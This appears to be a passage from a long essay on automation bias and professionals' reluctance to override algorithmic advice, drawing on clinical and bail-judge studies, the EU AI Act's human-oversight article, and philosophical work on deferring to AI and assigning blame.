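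In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined treating 60 patients for a made-up disease. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were worthless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

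The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of those with the low label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, and the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the low-label group. Their ratings for the low-label group were about right on average, but they had withheld an effective drug from 44% of those patients.

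The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because the first group got the drug more often. A physician who compared the two groups without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the AI had been right.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Both groups recovered equally often, so a difference in recovery rates cannot explain the ratings. Vinas and colleagues suggest an illusion of causality, in which people tend to credit a treatment when most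 patients get it and most recover.

The physicians had reason to defer at first. They knew nothing about the disease, could not examine patients and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully distinguish a bias from sensible deference. A doctor who can press on a patient's ribs has much better grounds for disagreeing. Nobody penalized the physicians for ignoring a label, so although the experiments are evidence of automation bias, they do not show that personal consequences for overriding made it worse.

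Other studies show how hard it is to tell whether wrong advice caused a wrong decision. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), but physicians who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The advice therefore explains at most the difference of about 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

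People may also accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Compliance bias could explain this, but so could a lack of time or recommendations that are hard to check. The same article describes a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice overall, so deference is far from universal among clinicians.

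### Judges whose overrides make things worse

Discouraging overrides can improve decisions if most overrides are mistakes. The strongest evidence that they sometimes are comes from the study of judges' discretion mentioned earlier. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, even if she agrees with its risk ratings. Angelova and colleagues controlled for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 70% it rated safest.

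To answer that question, the researchers had to estimate the behavior of defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge had jailed. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could base the estimate on similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. If reluctance had led these judges to override the algorithm less often, fewer released defendants would have missed court or been arrested.

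When an overseer introduces more errors than she corrects, reducing her good and bad overrides by the same proportion improves accuracy. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and she corrects 20% of its errors but overrides 4% of its correct recommendations. Accuracy falls to 88.4%. If fear of blame reduces those rates to 5% and 1%, accuracy rises to 89.6%, still slightly below what the algorithm achieves alone.

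However, the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and discouraging their overrides would do harm. It would be hard to exempt them, because the two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges apparently made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

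In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty for failed overrides leads people to drop the overrides they are least certain about first. This is useful only if people are more certain when they are right, and the weaker judges' behavior gives some reason to doubt that. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A penalty for releasing the wrong person could strengthen this reaction.

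The same researchers' study of judges facing re-election also suggests caution, since those judges followed the algorithm more closely before the vote and misconduct hardly changed. Better decisions require judges to give up mistaken overrides, and pressure to conform doesn't help them identify which those are. Albright found that recommendations changed the decisions of Kentucky judges who already had the risk ratings, but that evidence doesn't show whether the decisions they would otherwise have made were mistakes.

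### When a failing algorithm goes unnoticed

Algorithms can deteriorate, for example after a software update or when a hospital starts to see a different kind of patient. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier example falls from 90% accuracy to 80%, while its overseers still override the same share of its errors and the same share of its correct recommendations.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Overseer | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Final decisions correct |
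|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Willing (60% of errors, 4% of correct advice) | 96 | 92.4% |
| 90% | Reluctant (20% and 1%) | 29 | 91.1% |
| 80% | Willing | 152 | 88.8% |
| 80% | Reluctant | 48 | 83.2% |

Overseers' reluctance to override the algorithm lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points while the algorithm works well and by 5.6 points after it deteriorates. An institution that judges its overseers by their record in normal times may therefore underestimate how much accuracy it would lose if they stopped disagreeing with the algorithm.

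Doctors who are reluctant to override a tool also give less warning when it starts making more errors. In a department with 100 cases a month, overrides would rise from about 10 to 15 if doctors were willing to disagree with the tool, and from about 3 to 5 if they were reluctant. The proportional increase is similar, but an administrator could easily dismiss two extra overrides as chance. A very low override rate might even reassure her that the tool was accurate.

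The reasons behind overrides would also disappear. If the chest-pain doctor discharges the man and records that pressing his ribs brought on the pain, the tool's designers can learn that it needs a field for this finding. If she admits him against her judgment, the chart shows a patient who stayed for tests and had normal results. McLaughlin and Spiess argue more generally that the more closely people follow advice, the less their decisions reveal about what they know.

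In some settings, overrides are the only direct test of the advice. If judges jailed every defendant whom an algorithm recommended detaining, nobody would find out how many would have stayed out of trouble if released. The algorithm could be wrong about most of them for years without anyone noticing. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how such defendants behave only because some judges had released them.

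When an algorithm wrongly advises release, missed court dates and new arrests reveal the error even if every judge follows the advice. Judges' fear of overriding the algorithm therefore hides its errors most when its advice is too cautious.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, they must be able to deal with anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

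These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and criminal justice, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. But the provider controls only some causes of the bias, such as the screen design and the instructions. The hospital or court that uses the system controls workload, training and how far staff must answer for outcomes. Article 26 requires these users to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority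 and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should also cover awareness of the bias.

Awareness may help a doctor who clicks "admit" without thinking, but it does much less for a doctor with compliance bias. She already knows that the tool may be wrong, and the law already gives her the power to reject its advice. But she lacks protection if she uses that power carefully and the patient is harmed. A hospital might read "authority" and "support" in Article 26 as including such protection, but the words do not clearly require it.

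Some evidence suggests that a warning may not be enough to make overseers correct an AI's errors, even when overriding it places no extra burden on them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, others from one that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

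Participants could earn more by following the discriminatory AI, because the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and that AI predicted performance more accurately. Following it was therefore not simply a failure to spot errors. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They seem to have needed to know what their employer wanted from an override more than a reminder that the AI could be biased.

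Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might instead encourage too much overriding. A provider anxious to comply could design its system to make users doubt its output, and hospitals and patients would suffer when staff rejected good advice. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would probably have made more mistakes if they had overridden the algorithm more often.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions in which people worked. An expert might check time stamps, for instance, to see whether staff approved recommendations too quickly to have considered them. This could reveal inattention but would miss compliance bias, because a doctor who examined her patient thoroughly and then followed advice she disagreed with would leave a record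 of careful work.

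## Why professionals still override algorithms so often

Kentucky judges overrode the state's bail recommendation in about half of cases, and doctors in some hospitals override more than nine in ten drug-safety alerts. Anyone who believes in compliance bias has to explain these rates, because we might expect overrides to be rare if a failed override hurts professionals more than following advice that fails.

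### Losing faith in an algorithm after it errs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as grades and parole violations better than people did. Experts were skeptical. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one possible reason, that people quickly lose faith in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes.

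In their first experiment, 361 people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. For ten more students, everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

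Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and a person's results saw the model do better, but they still tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, while a person's errors mostly did not have this effect, even though they were larger.

These participants decided whether to rely on the model before seeing any of its ten forecasts, so nobody overrode a particular recommendation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Getting people to use an algorithm at all may therefore require letting them override it sometimes.

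People who have not seen an algorithm err often trust it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

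Logg and colleagues also compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on tasks that included forecasting world events. The professionals were less receptive than the public, giving little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. They seem to have been more attached to their own judgment than averse to algorithms. All they stood to lose by ignoring the advice was a better chance of winning an iPad, so the experiment could not reveal compliance bias.

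### Drug-safety alerts

When doctors order a drug by computer, the software may warn them about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that the rate has stayed high for two decades, and that doctors at the hospital it studied overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Doctors made these decisions in real practice, with the warnings on record, so the overrides challenge compliance bias more than the forecasting experiments do.

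However, doctors are right to override many alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Doctors may also override alerts because they see so many. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at the two Saudi hospitals it studied. Where doctors routinely dismiss alerts, overriding is normal, and norm theory predicts little extra regret when one override goes wrong. An alert also usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so accepting it means reversing her own decision.

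But some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care and judged 68.2% appropriate. Doctors made the others despite any fear of blame they felt, exposing patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

### Danish doctors and an AI test

In an experiment in late 2025, doctors discounted an AI's result even though they knew it was as accurate as a test they used routinely. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes how 372 Danish primary care physicians each assessed six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test, while others saw an AI's prediction based on the patient's medical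 history.

The researchers told physicians that either test would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), and a negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%). The table shows the estimates these figures imply for a patient whose risk a physician first put at 50%, and the estimates implied by the average weight physicians gave each test.

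| Result | Correct new estimate | Physicians with the dipstick | Physicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Overall, physicians changed their estimates 41% less after an AI result than after a dipstick result. About a third (34.1%) largely ignored the AI, compared with 6.7% for the dipstick. Physicians who did use the AI gave its positive results as much weight as the dipstick's, but gave its negative results too little. This also affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic.

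The same physicians could also give an algorithm too much weight. In a later part of the experiment, they saw both results and learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They changed their estimates about as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent, in effect counting the dipstick twice.

When Huang and colleagues asked physicians what had influenced their use of the AI, those who ignored it were more likely to mention distrust or not knowing how it worked. None mentioned liability. But malpractice lawsuits are almost nonexistent in Denmark, where injured patients can receive compensation without anyone blaming the doctor. The experiment shows that doctors may discount an AI without any legal reason, but it doesn't show how American doctors would balance distrust against fear of a lawsuit.

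Confidence may explain why the Danish physicians behaved so differently from those in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, who followed an AI's worthless labels. The Danish physicians were treating a common infection they knew well, while the others were treating a made-up disease. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure that confidence was the reason.

### Patients' opinions of doctors who use algorithms

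A doctor may also avoid an algorithm because patients will think less of her for using one. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students, clinic patients and medical students read about a doctor who either used a diagnostic aid or did not. In all four experiments, participants thought the doctor without an aid had the greatest diagnostic ability. The 131 medical students rated the unaided doctor higher than both doctors who followed the aid and doctors who overrode it in either direction.

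Newer evidence is mixed. Patient Care's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI* describes a January 2025 experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for a family doctor that differed only in what they mentioned about AI. *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) reports that participants considered doctors who mentioned AI less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if they used it only for paperwork. But Madanay and colleagues' participants were as willing to follow a radiologist whose AI agreed with her as one who had no AI. An advertisement may make AI use more noticeable than a consultation does.

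Dai and Tayur (2022) point out that patients may judge a doctor's skill or effort by whether she uses AI, and that she may use or avoid it to influence that judgment. This pressure differs from the fear of blame after an injury. Consulting an algorithm can make patients respect a doctor somewhat less, but following its advice can still protect her from blame if a patient is harmed.

### Adopting, consulting and departing

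Much of the apparent conflict between algorithm aversion and compliance bias disappears if we separate a professional's decisions about whether to adopt a tool, whether to consult it in a particular case, and whether to depart from its advice once that advice is on record.

| Decision | Reasons to avoid or reject the algorithm | Reasons to use or follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the tool | It has made visible mistakes; she trusts her own judgment more | It is more accurate; her institution endorses it |
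| Consulting it about a patient | She may look less able; its advice could later count against her | She is unsure what to do; its support could help her defend a decision |
| Departing from recorded advice | She knows something it does not; she distrusts it; most of its warnings are irrelevant | A failed override may bring more regret, blame or liability |

Compliance bias concerns only whether to depart from a recommendation that has already been given. The chest-pain doctor might vote against buying the tool and still admit a patient against her own judgment once its recommendation is in the patient's chart. Neither study's result conflicts with compliance bias, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied whether people adopt an algorithm, and the employee in Kornowicz and colleagues' experiment was choosing whom to consult.

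Drug alerts and the Danish experiment are harder to explain this way, because those doctors had already seen the advice. Doctors probably override alerts because many are irrelevant and dismissing them is routine. The Danish physicians had nothing to fear from rejecting advice about imaginary patients. Compliance bias would discourage overriding in both settings, but doctors will still override if they have stronger reasons to.

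### Leaving the algorithm switched off

A doctor who worries about contradicting an algorithm might avoid consulting it. Dai and Singh model this possibility mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*. In their model, a doctor chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, and may consult an AI first. Under the model's version of current law, she can be liable only if she gives the nonstandard treatment and it harms the patient. Her expected liability is higher if the AI recommended the standard treatment and lower if it recommended the nonstandard one. If she never consults the AI, neither side can use its advice in court.

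Suppose a doctor is confident enough to give a nonstandard treatment whatever the AI recommends. Let *α* be the chance that the standard treatment is right for the patient, *ρ* the AI's accuracy, and *L* the amount by which her expected liability for harming the patient rises if she went against the AI and falls if it supported her. She will harm the patient with probability *α*. When she does, the AI will have recommended the standard treatment with probability *ρ* and the nonstandard one with probability 1 − *ρ*. Consulting it therefore adds *α* × (2*ρ* − 1) × *L* to her expected liability. If that exceeds what she gains by consulting it, such as a fee from an insurer, she won't consult it.

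For example, suppose the net gain from consulting the AI is 1, and *L* and her ordinary liability for harmful nonstandard treatment are both 20. Suppose also that the difference between a good and a bad outcome for the patient is 100, and that both treatments pay the same. The table gives the values of *α* at which she would make each choice.

| What the physician does | AI is 75% accurate | AI is 90% accurate |
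|---|---|---|
| Consults the AI but gives the nonstandard treatment regardless | Below 10% | Below 6.25% |
| Gives the nonstandard treatment without consulting it | 10% to 20% | 6.25% to 7.5% |
| Consults the AI and follows it | 20% to 75% | 7.5% to 90% |
| Consults the AI but gives the standard treatment regardless | Above 75% | Above 90% |

In theory, then, fear of recorded disagreement alone can make a physician avoid consulting an AI. For some patients, she may even avoid a more accurate AI when she would consult a less accurate one. If *α* is 7%, she consults the 75% accurate AI but not the 90% accurate one, because the better AI is more likely to have contradicted her if she harms the patient. In this example, though, she avoids the better AI for a much narrower range of patients than the weaker one.

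This kind of avoidance does little harm in the model, because even without extra liability for contradicting the AI, the physician would consult it about these patients for the fee and then ignore its advice. Dai and Singh also find cases in which avoidance harms patients, but those depend on how much the nonstandard treatment pays. In practice, an overconfident doctor who avoids the AI could miss a useful warning.

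The model has not been fitted to data, and it assumes that a physician can choose not to consult the AI. If the tool runs automatically, the chest-pain doctor has no such choice and can avoid a recorded disagreement only by following its advice. The fear that keeps one doctor from opening an optional tool could therefore make another follow an automatic one.

### When each tendency should be stronger

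These explanations lead to predictions about when professionals will override more, although researchers have tested only some of them.

| Condition | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The institution endorses the tool | More adoption and fewer overrides | Partly tested: Kentucky judges released more defendants after a law recommended it, but Danish physicians discounted an AI they were asked to assume had clinical approval |
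| A log shows the advice and the decision | Fewer overrides if the tool runs automatically; fewer consultations if it is optional | Conjecture; Dai and Singh provide a model of optional use but no data |
| People can trace a severe error to the tool or to an override | More overriding after the tool's error; more following after a failed override | Conjecture for severe errors; Dietvorst and colleagues found that ordinary forecasting errors reduced adoption |
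| The professional judges the case before seeing the advice | More overriding | Conjecture; the Danish physicians all judged first, so there was no comparison |
| The software produces many alerts, few of them useful | More overriding, including of important alerts | Consistent with hospital records, which cannot establish the cause |
| The professional is confident in her own judgment | Less adoption and more overriding | Tested for adoption; conjecture for overriding recorded advice |

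Some evidence on confidence comes from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, who paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than other participants had. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

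Endorsement might also make using a tool less of a risk to a professional's reputation. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a study in which people preferred medical AI that had formal oversight, such as approval from the US Food and Drug Administration or testing by a local hospital. The study looked at which tools people would choose, so it doesn't show whether they would blame a doctor less for overriding an unapproved one.

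### Why an average override rate cannot settle the question

Even a high override rate can be too low if enough of the advice should be rejected. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors overrode about 60 of every 100 alerts. The overrides reviewed for appropriateness came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so they may not have been typical. If they were, about 41 of the 60 were appropriate and 19 were not.

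The reviewers' figure also leaves out the 40 alerts that doctors accepted. If doctors were right to accept all 40, they should have overridden only 41 alerts, not 60. But if 25 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant, they should have overridden 66, so they overrode too few despite the 19 mistaken overrides. We still would not know whether they accepted the irrelevant alerts out of fear, trust or haste.

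Distrust and compliance bias can also cancel each other out. In the earlier example, the chest-pain doctor should admit anyone whose risk is above 25%, but the extra penalty for a failed override lowers her threshold to 16.7%. Suppose the tool recommends admission and the evidence puts a patient's risk at 30%. She distrusts the tool and estimates only 20%. That is below 25% but above 16.7%, so she admits him only because of the extra penalty. The chart shows that she followed good advice, even though she gave the tool too little weight and was too afraid to override it.

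A high override rate can also hide how much recommendations matter. Kentucky judges overrode the state's recommendations about half the time, but released more defendants because of them.

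## Whether feeling less responsible for following is justified

A doctor who overrides a tool that is more accurate than she is will usually be wrong, unless she has evidence that the tool lacks. This is the best argument for asking more of someone who overrides than of someone who follows. The argument against it is that following is also a decision, and a doctor can make it carelessly.

### Who is right when they disagree

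Suppose, as in In-Mind's example, that an algorithm is right in 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor in 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. The algorithm alone is right in 14.25% of cases (0.95 × 0.15), and the doctor alone in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the algorithm is right in about 77% of those.

In practice their mistakes will often overlap, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose both are wrong in 4% of cases, rather than the 0.75% expected if their mistakes were independent. The doctor alone is wrong in 11% of cases and the algorithm alone in 1%, so the algorithm is right in 92% of their disagreements. Overlap makes overriding look worse, but it also makes agreement less reassuring. When the two agree, they are right 99.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 95.5% with this much overlap. *A Bayesian Framework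 for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who treat overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an AI's help than without it.

The 77% is also an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of disagreement. For example, 400 of 4,000 patients with chest pain might have a dangerous heart condition. We again assume that mistakes are independent, and that the doctor and the tool are each as accurate for ill patients as for well ones.

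| Disagreement | Cases | Tool right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool says ill, doctor says well | 210 | 57 | 27% |
| Tool says well, doctor says ill | 530 | 513 | 97% |
| All disagreements | 740 | 570 | 77% |

When the tool flags a patient whom the doctor thinks is well, the tool is probably wrong, because there are so many more well patients to flag by mistake. But she should usually admit him anyway, since his 27% risk is far above the admission thresholds of 2% and 5% at the two hospitals in the earlier example. When the tool advises discharge but the doctor thinks the patient is sick, his risk is only 3.2%. At the hospital with the 2% threshold, she should still override the tool and admit him, even though it is almost certainly right that he is well.

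Private information can change the answer again. Suppose that neither the tool nor the doctor's first judgment took into account the man's pain when she presses his ribs, and that such pain is ten times as common in well patients as in ill ones. His risk falls from 27% to 3.6%, and at the hospital with the 5% threshold she should send him home. But she must not count the same evidence twice. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, suggests that a clinician could first compare her view with the tool's using only the information they share, and then add whatever else she knows.

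Her confidence in the particular case matters too. Under the model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a physician who consults an AI should give the treatment it recommends unless, before consulting it, her confidence that this treatment was wrong exceeded the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must have been more than 95% sure. A physician who is right in 85% of cases overall may be that sure in a few of them, but her certainty justifies an override only if she is usually right when she feels it.

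### Deferring to an authority

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than they are to know about some subject. One view is that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, so that she no longer weighs them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the version for algorithms "AI preemptionism" and sets out the argument for it from track records. The argument is that if a tool is reliably better than a doctor, she will be right most often if she always adopts its answer, and mixing in her own reasons can only lower her accuracy.

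This works if the doctor has nothing to add, but not if she has evidence like the tender ribs. Lange also objects that an AI gives few signs that it is going wrong, such as hesitation or an obvious gap in its reasoning, and that users may assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. Lange proposes instead that a doctor treat the output as one reason among others. The doctor would defer to an established AI authority unless the question falls outside the area in which the tool has been validated, the tool shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the tool plausibly did not account for.

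Doctors who applied the last exception loosely could use it to excuse almost any override, since a tool nearly always leaves something out. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied knew things about defendants that the algorithm did not use, and still did worse when they overrode it. Evidence that the tool left out justifies an override only if it is strong enough to outweigh the tool's record.

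The case for deferring to an algorithm does not depend on whether it is an expert, though *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects an obligation to rely on AI because it denies that AI can have genuine expertise. A doctor needs a reason to disregard a thermometer's reading, even though the thermometer has no expertise.

Accuracy matters less when a disagreement is about values. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of intestinal bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding. The doctor and the AI could agree on the chance of each danger and still disagree about which to risk. The doctor might settle on a shorter course of the drug, which neither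 had proposed. The 77% calculation does not apply here, because it assumes two possible answers, one of which is correct.

### Justifying agreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a physician who disagrees with an AI bears the burden of proof. If a colleague disagreed with her, they could exchange reasons until one of them changed their mind. She can't do this with an AI, but she can't ignore its diagnosis either. Kempt and Nagel would therefore require a second physician's opinion whenever she and the AI disagree, but not when they agree.

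To support this, they imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before explaining why. Kempt and Nagel think the physician could not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems too strong, since the diagnosis would still be good evidence and the physician could take responsibility for relying on it.

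Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in their reply, *Agree to disagree*, that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, so the physician should be able to explain why the AI's output counts as confirmation. Pozzi and colleagues call the danger "false confirmation", in which an AI makes the same mistake as a clinician and so makes her more confident in her wrong answer.

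The calculation partly supports Jongsma and Sand. If the doctor and the algorithm are both wrong in 4% of cases, about one in 22 of their agreed answers is a mistake, and nothing in the exchange would alert her to it. But when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. It is therefore reasonable to look more closely at disagreements, as long as the doctor still examines the patient when she and the algorithm agree.

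### Two ways of following badly

According to Mishra, people are morally responsible for harm only if they had control over what they did and either knew the relevant facts or were at fault for not knowing them. A doctor who can reject a tool's advice and knows that the tool sometimes makes mistakes meets both conditions whether she follows the advice or overrides it. She also has the same professional duty to decide in either case. It is therefore a mistake for her to feel less responsible merely because she followed the advice.

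She can fail in that duty in two ways. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define weak automation bias as following a system without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it, which they regard as negligence. A doctor does this if she admits the man without examining his ribs. They define strong automation bias as following the system despite being aware of such evidence, which they regard as excessive deference. A doctor does this if she finds the tenderness, thinks it shows that he is well, and still admits him because she trusts the tool too much.

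Their example of a loan officer shows why an AI's good track record may not be enough to justify following it. The officer tentatively judges that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income will repay a loan, but an AI rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data included too few people with this kind of income, yet follows the rating because the AI has usually been right. The officer should have given the rating less weight, because the AI's general record is weak evidence of its accuracy for applicants its data hardly covered. A doctor who relies on a tool for an unusual patient could make the same mistake.

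It is harder to show that deference is irrational when the person has no such specific warning. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an AI's help. In 67 cases the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the experts may have had equally good reasons in all 67 cases, and a bad outcome alone does not show that a decision was biased. The totals are better evidence. They suggest that the experts deferred slightly too readily, although a difference of nine cases could easily be chance.

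Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check. They distinguish strong automation bias from deference caused by institutional pressure. They mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the risk to themselves.

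A doctor with compliance bias is in a similar position. Following a tool to protect herself seems harder to excuse than trusting it too much. Her hospital shares the blame if it would have punished her for a careful override, but this pressure does not mean she had no choice.

### Those who adopted the system

Kempt and Nagel consider the argument that responsibility for following an accurate tool may move to the people who approved it. They compare such a tool to an approved drug. Society accepts that the drug will harm some patients, and has rules for compensating them. If regulators have certified that an AI is accurate, a physician who follows it to a wrong diagnosis might be somewhat less responsible, because she had good reason to expect it to be right.

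Kempt and Nagel reply that the physician must still make her own diagnosis, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. That does not quite follow, because the hospital could answer for buying the tool and the developer for testing it badly. But those are different decisions from the doctor's, since the hospital judged the tool good enough for its patients in general, and nobody there examined this man's ribs. If she and the hospital each leave his case to the other, nobody will have made a considered decision about him.

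One person's culpability also does not shrink because someone else is at fault. A doctor who fails to examine her patient is just as careless if the tool's developer concealed a fault in it. Compensation is different, because a court can divide it between the doctor and the developer. A doctor who followed a faulty tool may therefore reasonably owe less than an equally careless doctor who overrode a good tool and has nobody to share the cost with.

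In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries about the opposite problem, that the person nearest to an accident will take blame that belongs to others. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, involves an override. Operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

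In another case, in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its safety driver, who was looking down, failed to intervene. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving.

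Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public learned of these accidents only after months of investigation, whereas blame often falls on operators in the first days after an accident.

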